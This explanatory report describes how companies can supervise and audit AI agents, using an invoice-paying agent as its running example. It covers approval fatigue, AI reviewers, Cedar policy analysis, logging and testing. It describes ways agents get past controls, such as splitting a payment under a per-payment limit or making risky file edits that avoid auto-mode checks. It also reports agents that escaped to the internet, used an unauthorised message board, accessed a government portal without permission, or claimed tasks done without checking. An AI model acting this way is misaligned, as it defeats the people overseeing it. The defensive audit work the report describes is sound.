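Suppose the accountant approves a payment of $3,120 and the agent then submits one for $3,210. The payment system should store the approved request and release only that one, so any change needs a new approval. Approvals that cover later actions are riskier. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy tries to limit this risk by asking again if a later command looks suspicious.

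### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes instead of checking it independently. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention over a long run of mostly harmless requests. An accountant who has just approved 200 correct payments has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and she is probably tired of checking.

Most figures on how often people approve agents' requests come from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, its coding agent. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* repeats an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Most of the requests are probably safe, so these rates alone don't show that people are inattentive. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents,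 compared with 3% of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully or just have more opinions about them. Also, 62% of users have at some point turned off the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about running commands.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. But The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's data, shows that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This may suit programming, where people can undo many mistakes, but an accountant who steps in after a payment has gone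 out is too late to stop it.

Experiments with planted errors provide more direct evidence, because the researchers know which actions the reviewers should have stopped. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to support replacing human approval with an AI reviewer, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers were also not working on their own code and had little to lose.

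A university study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), found a higher catch rate, but still a low one. In the study, 36 programmers used a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

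A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

Yan studied 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. People who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of these excessive actions. Another group, who first wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, blocked only about 40%. They set 81% of their rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

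The group that wrote rules received about 11 requests each instead of 18, but their decisions were no better. Some of the approvals may have been deliberate. For example, 88% of the people who decided on every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few users would mind. Yan added people to the rule-writing group after the random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

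Better displays may not help much either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built one that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence. Twelve people judging a web-browsing agent's answers were right 77% of the time with this display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside each requirement contributed to the higher confidence, because they appeared even when the agent wrongly reported meeting the requirement.

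### How much can one accountant review?

If 8% of the invoice agent's 10,000 monthly payments exceed $500, the accountant has 800 payments to review. At four minutes each, this takes about 53 hours a month. Over 22 working days, that is about 36 payments and almost two and a half hours a day.

Four minutes may not be enough for a careful review. Participants in the display experiment averaged just under four minutes per answer and got about a quarter wrong. The programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. An invoice is probably easier to check than code, but the company should time some careful reviews before it relies on the 53-hour figure.

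The company can trade workload against exposure by moving the threshold. Suppose 25% of payments exceed $200, 3% exceed $1,000 and 1% exceed $2,000, and the agent gets 1% of payments wrong at every size:

| Approval needed above | Payments to review | Hours per month | Most that unreviewed mistakes can release |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2,500 | 167 | $15,000 |
| $500 | 800 | 53 | $46,000 |
| $1,000 | 300 | 20 | $97,000 |
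| $2,000 | 100 | 7 | $198,000 |

The last column is the expected number of unreviewed mistakes times the threshold. With a $500 threshold, for example, 1% of 9,200 payments is 92 mistakes of at most $500 each. Real losses would be lower, since most payments are well below the threshold.

Lowering the threshold from $500 to $200 would cut the exposure by up to $31,000 but add 113 hours of work. It could also make the accountant worse at reviewing the largest payments. At a 1% error rate, 8 of the 800 payments over $500 are wrong. If she catches 80% of these when reviewing 36 payments a day, but only 40% when reviewing 114, her misses rise from about two to about five. These catch rates are invented, but Anthropic's results suggest the effect is real.

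### Choosing the checkpoints

IMDA recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, and it counts payments as irreversible. If the company required approval for every payment, the accountant would need 667 hours a month to approve them. The company therefore has to consider severity and reversibility together when deciding which payments need approval.

An agent can take minor, reversible actions, such as labelling an invoice, without asking, and staff can check a sample later. For minor actions that are hard to undo, such as a $40 payment, limits on their number and total value are usually enough. If an action is serious but reversible, a delay may work as well as an approval. For example, the company could hold a change to its payment schedule for a day so that staff can cancel it. Approval is most useful before actions that are both serious and hard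 to undo, such as a $20,000 payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give deleting critical records as an example, and would also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software professionals based permission decisions on risk, scope and environment, and cared about whether they could undo an action.

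Unusual actions may deserve review even when the amount is small. Ordinary code could send the accountant every first payment to a new supplier, or any invoice for three times a supplier's usual amount. These rules would add far fewer reviews than lowering the threshold for all payments, and the accountant would have a specific reason to look closely at each request.

### Finding out whether the review is real

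IMDA advises organisations to track how long reviewers take to respond and how often they reject or change the agent's actions (the override rate). It warns that very short response times or a low override rate may be signs of rubber-stamping. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action took about eight seconds per decision. At that speed, the accountant would finish her 800 payments in less than two hours.

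The override rate is harder to interpret, because a low rate can mean either a good agent or an inattentive reviewer. Suppose the accountant refuses 8 of the 800 payments. If only those 8 were wrong, she caught every error, but if another 32 were wrong too, she caught only one in five.

The company can tell these cases apart by planting errors. Each month, it could add 20 false requests to the queue, such as invoices for goods that never arrived, and set the payment system never to pay them even if she approves. The share she refuses is an estimate of her catch rate, and

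real errors ≈ real payments refused ÷ catch rate

If she refuses 18 of the 20, her catch rate is 90%, and her 8 refusals of real payments suggest that about 9 real payments were wrong. If she refuses only 4 of the 20, her catch rate is 20%, and the same 8 refusals suggest that 40 were wrong.

This calculation assumes that all 8 refusals were correct and that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Twenty is also a small sample, and a reviewer who catches 18 of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 68% to 99%, so the company should combine several months of results.

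An organization can't learn how well its reviewers are doing by asking them. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. Showing reviewers their results may help. The programmers fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions performed, though some of this improvement may have come from practice.

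### Letting a second AI system approve

Some AI companies now offer a second AI system as the approver. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes one for Codex, its coding agent. Codex's sandbox limits stay the same, but when Codex asks to go beyond them, a separate reviewer agent decides instead of the user. Anthropic's version, called auto mode, looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands approvals back to the user.

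These systems can review far more requests than people can, and fatigue doesn't affect them. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers, and its performance didn't decline in long sessions. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, then tried it on attacks designed to get past it. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

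Anthropic also paid another firm, Trajectory Labs, to test resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newer models with auto mode on, and only 0.09% succeeded with all approvals off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. OpenAI's reviewer made a bigger difference, reducing the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%.

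Auto mode did much worse in a test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, and that many risky changes avoided the check because the agent made them by editing files. Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands, which are easier to recognise than ordinary commands that the user never authorised. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether models can recognise missing authorisation, using pairs of requests for the same operation, one authorised and one not. Three models got both requests right in 4, 20 and 23 of 24 pairs, so the choice of reviewer matters a lot.

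An AI reviewer may also share the agent's errors, as Gekker and colleagues warned. Daniel Vaughan's *AI to AI code reviews* (2026), a blog post about a study of 248,641 proposed code changes, reports that AI reviewers left fewer comments on code from their own product. Codex's reviewer, for example, belongs to the same model family as Codex. But the reviewers could have left fewer comments because they made fewer trivial complaints or because they caught fewer errors, so this is weak evidence that shared errors are common.

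People and AI reviewers can miss the same things. Anthropic's testers refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, and 137 (15%) of the 937 that it blocked. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

An AI reviewer can instead select which cases a person sees, but the person still has to judge them well. Yan tested this with a third group, whose members saw only the requests that a model forwarded. The model forwarded all seven excessive actions, and the participants approved 46% of them.

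The invoice company could use an AI reviewer in this way for the 9,200 payments that the accountant never sees. If 92 are wrong, and the reviewer flags 60% of those and 2% of the correct ones, the accountant would get about 55 real mistakes and 182 false alarms. Checking them would take her about 16 more hours a month, and 37 mistakes would still go through. She might also start to approve flagged payments out of habit, because about three in every four flags would be false alarms, so the company should plant some of its false requests among them.

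The accountant should still decide whether to approve payments over $500, whatever the AI reviewer concludes. Anthropic similarly recommends that its users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their business runs on.

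## How can an auditor inspect the control design?

An inspection of the design should conclude whether the controls, if they work as specified, would keep the agent within its stated limits. For the invoice agent, the auditor has to determine whether the agent has any way to pay more than $500 on an invoice without an accountant's approval. In its *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks assessors to determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". Inspecting the design can't establish whether the controls operate as intended, so the auditor also needs trials.

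NIST's guide to assessing controls, SP 800-53A, has three methods. An online summary of the guide, *800-53a*, defines them as follows:

- To examine is to review, observe or analyse documents, mechanisms or activities. The auditor might read the payment limits in the gateway's settings.
- To interview is to hold discussions with people in the organisation. The auditor might ask who approves payments when the accountant is on leave.
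- To test is to run a mechanism or activity under set conditions and compare the result with the expected one. The auditor might try to release $501.

Interviews are good for finding things that nobody wrote down, such as an emergency login that engineers share. The auditor then has to confirm the engineers' answers by examining or testing, because the answers alone aren't sufficient evidence. Each method can vary in depth (how closely the auditor looks) and coverage (how many items the auditor looks at), and NIST designed the procedures so that assessors can adapt them. For the invoice agent, the auditor could read every rule about payments but only a sample of the rules for looking up purchase orders.

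### Agents, owners and versions

The auditor first needs to know which agents exist. A central register is a good starting point, but it may omit agents that someone set up without telling anyone. The auditor can compare it with records that don't depend on registration, such as the payment system's list of logins and the bills from model providers. If the register lists 12 agents with access to payments but the payment system has 14 logins that don't belong to people, the company needs to explain the other two.

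The company should have a record of each agent's identity, its named owner, who approved it and which credentials it uses, as Infosecurity Magazine recommends. The auditor should also speak to the owner, since the register may name someone who has left the company.

The auditor then records the exact versions of the model, instructions, tools and policy under review. Song argues that most changes to an agent's behaviour start outside the team that owns the agent. A provider may retire a model, another department may revise a rule, or a connected system may change its data format. Song recommends a release manifest, a record of the versions that go live together, so that the company can restore them all if something goes wrong. An auditor can use the same manifest to define what the inspection covers.

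A new model would affect any audit conclusion that depends on the model following its instructions. It wouldn't affect the conclusion about the $500 limit if the payment system enforces that limit, but a new policy file might.

### Data flows and trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that the company trusts to different degrees. An email from a supplier crosses one when it reaches the model, and the model's payment request crosses another when it reaches the gateway. The auditor should trace each fact that the policy uses back to its source:

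| Fact | Source | Could the model or an email make it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is asking | Login that the gateway verifies | No |
| Payment amount | The agent's request | Yes |
| Invoice number | The agent's request | Yes |
| Amount already paid on the invoice | Payment records, looked up by invoice number | Yes, if the invoice number is wrong |
| Supplier's bank account | Supplier record, looked up by supplier number | Yes, if the supplier number is wrong |

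The last two facts come from the company's own records, but the agent's request determines which record the gateway looks up. If the model gives invoice 8813 as 8831, the gateway will look up 8831 and find that the company has paid nothing on it.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway that checks agents' tool calls against written policies. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule that allows bulk discounts to platinum customers who order at least 50 items, except on limited-edition or seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from a verified login token that the model can't alter, but the quantity and product types come from the model's request. The gateway refuses any request that lists a limited-edition product, but a request can pass if the model gives the wrong product type. The auditor therefore has to check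 whether the discount tool looks up the product type itself.

The software that connects an agent to its policy can also limit what the policy can check. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, documentation for an agent-building toolkit, describes a check that treats the user as the requester and uses the same resource for every call. A rule about a particular supplier would therefore have to rely on the supplier number in the model's request.

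The map should also include shared services that people don't usually think of as the agent's tools. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in an internal service for distributing software packages to reach the internet. A map of only the agents' official tools would not have shown this route.

### Effective permissions

The auditor should work out the agent's effective permissions from the live configuration before relying on any document about them:

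1. List every credential the agent can use, including any stored in its files, settings or mailbox.
2. Get the rights of each credential from the system that enforces them, including rights that come from membership of a group.
3. List the tools the agent can call and the credentials that those tools use.
4. Check whether any of these rights give access to another credential, tool or agent. If so, add it to the list and repeat the process.
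5. When a round adds nothing new, compare the result with the approved permissions.

An auditor who reads only the access rules won't see who gains rights through groups. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a hypothetical app for sharing to-do lists, where one rule lets people read a list if they belong to its group of readers. When a user, Andrew, adds the interns' team to that group, an intern, Aaron, can read the list, although no rule mentions him and nobody has changed the policy.

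Cutler and colleagues also explain why it helps to keep access rules separate from an application's code. If the rules are scattered through the code, an auditor has to read the code to find them, and a programmer can easily reverse a rule by leaving out a "not". With Cedar, the open-source language they describe, developers write the rules in separate files that the application consults. AWS developed Cedar and uses it in its gateway for agents.

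A policy file can exist without anything enforcing it. Trend Micro's *Configure Policy Engine for AgentCore Gateway* warns that agents can call any tool available through an AWS gateway that has no policy engine attached. The auditor therefore has to confirm that an engine is attached and that it is in "ENFORCE" mode, in which it allows or denies operations. The auditor should take the list of tools from the gateway's configuration, not from the agent, because the gateway hides tools that the current policy would always deny. A policy change could make those tools available.

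For the invoice agent, the comparison might look like this:

| Operation | Approved permission | Live configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice emails | Last 90 days | Whole mailbox, back to 2019 |
| Draft a payment | One per invoice | Any number per invoice |
| Release a payment | Up to $500; $2,000 per supplier per week; 600 payments and $100,000 per day | Up to $500; 600 payments and $100,000 per day |
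| Change bank details | No | Yes, because the login belongs to the "accounts staff" group |
| Export the supplier list | Not mentioned | Yes |

Some of these differences may mean the document is out of date. For example, the company may have decided that the agent needs older emails to settle disputes. But whoever is responsible for the risk should make that decision and record it. If the engineers just edit the document to match the system, the next auditor will find no difference, and the agent will have gained access that nobody approved.

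### Linking threats to controls and evidence

The auditor next checks whether each threat has a control backed by evidence. A published list of threats helps because the agent's builders may have missed some. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is a list of ten risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance. Most entries include a real example, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data.

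For the invoice agent, the auditor might fill in the list like this:

| OWASP risk | Example | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | An email tells the agent to pay a supplier the company owes nothing | The gateway requires an open purchase order | Gateway rule and the source of its order data |
| Tool misuse | The agent splits a large payment into small ones | A limit on the total paid per invoice | Policy file and an analysis of it |
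| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent finds an accountant's password in an old email | The payment system requires a physical key as well as a password | Login settings |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to a tool contains malicious code | Staff review each new version before use | Version list and review records |
| Unexpected code execution | An attachment leads the agent to run a command | The agent has no tool for running commands | Live list of tools |
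| Memory and context poisoning | The agent stores a false note that a supplier has changed banks | Account numbers come only from supplier records | Data-flow map and payment tool settings |
| Insecure communication between agents | A false message appears to come from the purchasing agent | The gateway verifies each sender | Identity settings |
| Cascading failures | One wrong price leads to hundreds of wrong payments | Daily limits on payments | Payment system settings |
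| Exploitation of human trust | A convincing explanation leads the accountant to approve a false invoice | The approval screen shows the company's own records | The screen and its data sources |
| Rogue agents | The agent continues to pay after staff tell it to stop | Staff can block its login | Shutdown procedure and login settings |

An empty cell in the control column is a gap in the design, while an empty cell in the evidence column means the auditor has only the company's word for the control. If a control is a sentence in the agent's instructions, the auditor should mark it as model-dependent. The auditor should also look for controls that appear in many rows, because one mistake in the gateway's settings could then expose the company to several threats.

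Song proposes keeping this kind of table in a form that software can check. Each rule for the agent gets a permanent number, and every test and runtime policy refers to the rules it covers. A program can then report any rule that has no test, but the auditor still has to work out whether any rules are missing from the table. OWASP's list is about security, so the company should add rows for ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a $48 invoice as $480.

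### When permitted actions add up to a forbidden one

An agent may be able to combine permissions that look safe when the auditor reads them separately. Suppose the company writes its gateway's policy in Cedar, and the live file contains this rule for payments:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"ReleasePayment",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount <= 500 };
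```

The rule permits the invoice agent to release a payment if the amount in its request is $500 or less. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so a request for $501 fails.

A supplier sends an invoice for $5,000. The gateway refuses if the agent requests a single payment of $5,000, but it allows ten payments of $500, so the company pays the whole invoice without the accountant seeing it. This could happen without an attacker, because a model that persists after a refusal might try smaller amounts until one works.

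If a₁, a₂ and so on are the payments on one invoice, the rule requires only that each payment satisfy aᵢ ≤ 500. The company wanted to limit their total:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ 500

The corrected rule adds the amount already paid on the invoice:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"ReleasePayment",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input.amount <= 500 &&
  context.paidOnInvoice + context.input.amount <= 500
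};
```

After one payment of $500, `paidOnInvoice` is 500, so the gateway refuses the second request and the rest of the invoice goes to the accountant. The first condition is still useful because a refund could make the earlier total negative, and without that condition the gateway would then allow a payment above $500.

The correction works only if `paidOnInvoice` is accurate. As AWS's *Temporal policies* explains, a standard Cedar policy evaluates only the current request, so another system has to supply the total. Firma, an open-source project, handles payment splitting by calculating running totals separately and passing them to the policy. If those totals were updated only every five minutes, the agent could make all ten payments before the total included the first. The auditor therefore has to find out where the total comes from and when it is updated.

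AWS offers an extended version of Cedar that can keep a running total itself. It records the events in each session, which is one continuous period of an agent's work. If the invoice agent starts a new session for every email, ten emails could produce ten sessions, each starting with a total of zero. For payments, the total should come from the company's payment records.

The other limits in the approved permissions don't solve the problem either. A limit of $2,000 per supplier per week would only slow the agent down, since it could still make all ten $500 payments over three weeks. A limit on the total paid per invoice can also fail if the supplier sends ten $500 invoices for one $5,000 order, or if the agent gives a different invoice number for each payment. The company could prevent this by also counting payments against the purchase order.

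An auditor looking for dangerous combinations of permissions will usually do better to start from an outcome the company can't accept, such as a large invoice paid without approval, and look for any series of permitted actions that leads to it. Checking every pair of permissions would miss split payments, because the agent makes them by using the same permission ten times.

### Checking every possible request

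A real policy may contain hundreds of rules that affect each other, and nobody can try every request. Formal policy analysis, like Progent, uses a solver to find values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or prove that none exist. The auditor uses it to check whether the policy permits any request that breaks a stated requirement.

For the invoice agent, the analysis has four steps:

1. The auditor states the rule, which is that no payment may bring the total for an invoice above $500.
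2. Software translates the policy into a logical formula. The requester, action, amount and earlier total are unknowns in the formula.
3. The solver looks for a request r that the policy allows and that breaks the rule:

   allowed(r) and paid(r) + amount(r) > 500

4. If such a request exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample. If none exists, the policy satisfies the rule for every request that the language can express.

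Under the original policy, the solver could return a $500 request for an invoice on which the company has already paid $500. It would find nothing under the corrected policy, which permits a payment only if the total paid stays at or below $500.

The auditor has to check the right rule. If the stated rule is that no single payment may exceed $500, the solver will correctly report that the original policy satisfies it, but the agent could still split the $5,000 invoice into payments of $500 or less. If the requests don't include the total of earlier payments, the auditor can't express the rule about invoices.

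AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source tool that compares two policies and reports whether the new one is equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or a mixture. An auditor could use it to compare the approved policy with the live one and investigate any difference. The tool is more useful when a mistake is hard to see. In one of AWS's examples, a policy blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and somebody adds a condition so that the block applies only to orders of more than 200. The condition may look stricter, but it makes the policy more permissive, because an order of 73 limited-edition items can now get a discount.

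*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes how AWS proved that five such analyses are correct. If an analysis reports that a policy satisfies a rule, no valid request breaks that rule, and any violation it reports is real. A demonstration tool checked the policies of eight example applications and found possible mistakes in three. Each check typically took well under a tenth of a second. Torlak works at AWS and the applications were small examples, so the results show that the method is practical, but not how many mistakes it would find in a company's own policies.

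The proof also depends on several things outside the policy:

- The solver has to be correct. Torlak's proofs take this for granted.
- The facts in each request have to be true. If the payment records are wrong, a correct rule can allow a wrong payment.
- Every request has to pass through the gateway, with the policy attached and enforced.
- The stated rule has to be the one the company needs.

An error in a rule can also let through a payment that the company meant to block. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during a decision. Suppose the company writes the weekly supplier limit as a separate rule that forbids payments above a weekly total of $2,000, and the gateway fails to supply that total. Cedar ignores the forbidding rule, and the payment goes ahead under the rule that permits payments up to $500. If the company had put the weekly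 limit inside the permitting rule, Cedar would have ignored that rule instead and denied the payment. Cedar has a validator that finds most of these errors in advance, so the auditor should check that the company runs it and gives it an accurate description of the request data.

AWS also lets companies describe a policy in ordinary English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. Automated analysis then checks for problems such as conditions that nobody could meet. It wouldn't catch a limit of $5,000 that should have been $500, because a policy with either limit is valid, so someone who knows the intended limit has to read the translated policy.

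### What the logs must record

The auditor also inspects whether the logs would allow someone to reconstruct an action later. Suppose the company corrects its policy by adding the missing limits per invoice and per supplier, and calls the result version 32. For the $460 payment to Hartley Supplies, a sufficient record might then contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity | Invoice agent, using its own login, for the accounts department |
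| Inputs | Hartley's email with invoice 8813, and the matching purchase order |
| Action requested | Release $460 |
| Permissions in force | Up to $500 per invoice and $2,000 per supplier per week |
| Policy version | 32 |
| Decision and reason | Allowed; the supplier had received $1,200 that week |
| Approver | None required |
| Result | The payment system confirmed the payment at 10:42 |

The policy version matters because the company may have changed the rules since the payment. The inputs matter because a record of only the actions can show that the agent paid a false invoice but not which email led it to do so. Infosecurity Magazine suggests choosing one important action from the previous week and trying to explain it from existing records alone. Before deployment, the auditor can do this with a payment from a trial.

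The result should come from the system that carried out the action. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) studied the records of 45 sessions with coding agents. The agents requested 3,548 changes to files, and 40 of these never succeeded. A log that recorded only requests would show all 40 as complete. The agents' reports of progress were much less reliable as evidence. They marked 322 tasks as complete after editing files, but 186 of these (58%) had no test or other check between the edit and the claim. Much of that work may have been correct, but the records didn't show that it was.

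An agent must not be able to alter these logs, because people use them to check what it did. If the agent could delete entries, a missing payment record would not prove that there was no payment. If the agent wrote the entries itself and misread $48 as $480, it could also record the wrong invoice amount. The gateway and payment system should therefore write the logs, and the agent's login should not have permission to change them.

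A company can also make changes detectable by linking the entries. Khan and Kumar K S give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous hash:

hashₙ = SHA-256(hashₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

SHA-256 is a standard formula that gives a completely different code, or hash, if the contents change at all. Anyone who edits an old entry would have to recalculate every later hash to hide the change. A person with full control of the log could do that, so the company should regularly store the latest hash somewhere that person can't reach.

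Detailed logs can also create a security risk. Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of the 45 sessions. Their own log avoids this by leaving out the content of messages and files, but an investigator then can't use it to see what the agent read. The invoice company needs that content, so it should remove passwords and keys before storing the rest, and restrict who can read the log.

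The auditor should also check how long the company keeps its logs. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal on June 18, 2026, and that the agency concerned, Services Australia, received no notice until September 10, 84 days later. A company that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had no record of the access by then.

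### Writing up a finding

A useful finding explains what is wrong, what the auditor compared it with, what could happen and what would fix it. Auditors often call these parts the condition, criterion, consequence and remedy. For the split payments under the uncorrected policy, version 31, the auditor could write:

| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Condition | On June 1, policy version 31 limited each payment to $500 but did not limit the total paid on an invoice or to a supplier. The payment system also allowed several payments per invoice. |
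| Criterion | The approved permissions allow one draft payment per invoice and $2,000 per supplier per week, and require an accountant to release any payment above $500. |
| Consequence | The agent could pay an invoice of up to $100,000 in one day without approval, by making 200 payments of $500. Only the daily limit would stop it. |
| Remedy | Before launch, the policy owner should add the approved weekly limit per supplier and a limit on the total paid per invoice and per purchase order, using the payment records. The auditor should then repeat the analysis and try to split a payment. |

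The auditor has to choose the criterion carefully, because ten payments of $500 don't break a rule against payments above $500. If the company had no approved limit on payments per invoice, the auditor would have to ask the head of accounts what the $500 rule was for and get the answer in writing. Without that answer, the engineers could reasonably reply that the system does what the document says.

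The finding is about the design, so it is valid even if the agent has never split a payment. The auditor should still describe a realistic consequence. If the company never receives invoices above $5,000, the auditor should say so, although a false invoice could be for any amount.

### What an inspection can miss

An inspection can find missing controls only for threats that somebody has thought of. Sotiropoulos and colleagues based OWASP's list on past incidents, so it may not include new kinds of failure. The list does cover false messages between agents, but an auditor would normally look for these in the channels the company set up. In the July evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, according to the investigation that Infosecurity Magazine cites. An auditor who checked only the official channels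 would not have inspected that board.

Limits that don't depend on a particular threat give some protection against threats that nobody has listed. For example, the daily limit of $100,000 applies to wrong payments whatever their cause. The auditor can also ask people who didn't build the agent to look for ways to misuse it, and add what they find to the table. Neither method can show that the table is complete.

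Agents from other companies are harder to inspect. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations follow shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. An auditor can ask to see every configuration in the first case, but in the other two, interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

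Suppose a supplier starts using its own agent to send invoices and answer questions about them. The invoice company's auditor probably can't see that agent's instructions, model version or permissions. The auditor can inspect the company's side of the connection, where the gateway should treat every message from the supplier's agent as untrusted, as it would an email. The company can also ask the supplier for an independent assessment and for notice of major changes.

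A vendor's agent that works inside the company's systems is a bigger problem, because it may have access to confidential records while the auditor can't see its internal controls. The auditor can still check its login, its permissions and the company's logs of its activity. If a limit exists only inside the vendor's product, the auditor should report it as unverified and assess the risk as if the limit didn't exist.

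## How can an auditor test whether the controls work?

An auditor can inspect the invoice agent's policy to confirm that it sends every payment above $500 to the accountant, but still has to find out whether the payment system holds a payment of $501.

An auditor can test a control directly or test the whole system. In a direct test, the auditor submits a forbidden request to the control without using the model and checks that the control refuses it. In a whole-system test, the auditor gives the working agent a set of tasks, records any forbidden actions it attempts and checks whether the controls stop them.

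The PCAOB ranks four kinds of evidence about a control, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, observing their work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. A direct test provides the strongest kind. The PCAOB also recommends walkthroughs, in which an auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the financial records, using the same documents and systems as the staff. For the invoice agent, the auditor could follow a $312 invoice from the supplier's email to the company's accounts and note every check on the way. The auditor then has to test each of those checks.

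### What each kind of test can show

To test the $500 limit directly, the auditor can use a copy of the payment system with test accounts and the agent's own login. The auditor first submits a payment of $500, which should go through, and then one of $500.01 on a new invoice, which the system should refuse. The first payment checks that the login and server are working. Without it, the auditor could mistake a refusal caused by an expired login or a server outage for evidence that the limit works.

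When two controls enforce the same limit, the auditor has to test each one separately. If the gateway refuses the $500.01 payment, the request never reaches the payment system, so the auditor can't tell whether that system's own limit is missing. To find out, the auditor can switch off the gateway's policy in the test copy and send the request again. The auditor should also use the agent's login to try to reach the payment system without going through the gateway. Even a $1 payment should fail, because only the gateway has the payment system's password.

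Direct tests cover only the requests that the auditor thinks of submitting. They don't show how often the model would attempt something forbidden, or whether it makes good use of the actions it may take. Whole-system tests can provide evidence on both, but their results need careful reading:

| What the agent does | What the controls do | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Never attempts the forbidden action | Nothing | The model behaved well in this run, but the control is still untested |
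| Attempts it | Refuse | The control worked on this request, and the model's restraint isn't enough by itself |
| Attempts it | Let it through | The control is missing or broken |
| Gets the forbidden result through permitted actions | Allow every step | The design has a gap |

Suppose the limit is broken and the agent tries to exceed it in 2% of tasks. One direct test, in which the auditor tries to exceed the limit, would find the fault. An auditor who only observes 100 tasks has a 13% chance of missing it, which is the chance that the agent never tries to exceed the limit in those tasks (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

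Whole-system tests are better at finding harm that the permissions allow. IMDA describes a trial that Google and several Singapore government agencies ran with agents that operate a computer and browser. One agent helped citizens apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application didn't need. A record of its reasoning showed that it sometimes judged the details relevant, or assumed that it had to pass on everything it received. A direct test of the application form would not have found this, because the form accepts those details from anyone.

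The same trial used agents to test other companies' chatbots for safety. The testers built a malicious chatbot whose replies contained harmful instructions, and the agent sometimes visited web addresses that the chatbot gave it. IMDA suggests a list of permitted websites as one remedy. An auditor could test that list by requesting an address that isn't on it.

A company can't replace these tests with results from ordinary conversations with the model. In an international exercise reported by AISI, one model's safety pass rate on agent tasks was at most about 57% in any language, and another's was at most about 35%. In an earlier exercise with conversational tasks, the best rates were about 99%. The two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the gap is only a rough indication that agents are harder to make safe.

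IMDA recommends testing the whole workflow, including whether the agent calls the right tools in the right order, with the right permissions and inputs. It also recommends testing agents both individually and together, since one compromised agent can affect the others. The test environment should closely resemble the real one but should not let an untested agent affect real systems, because some agents have reached real systems during evaluations.

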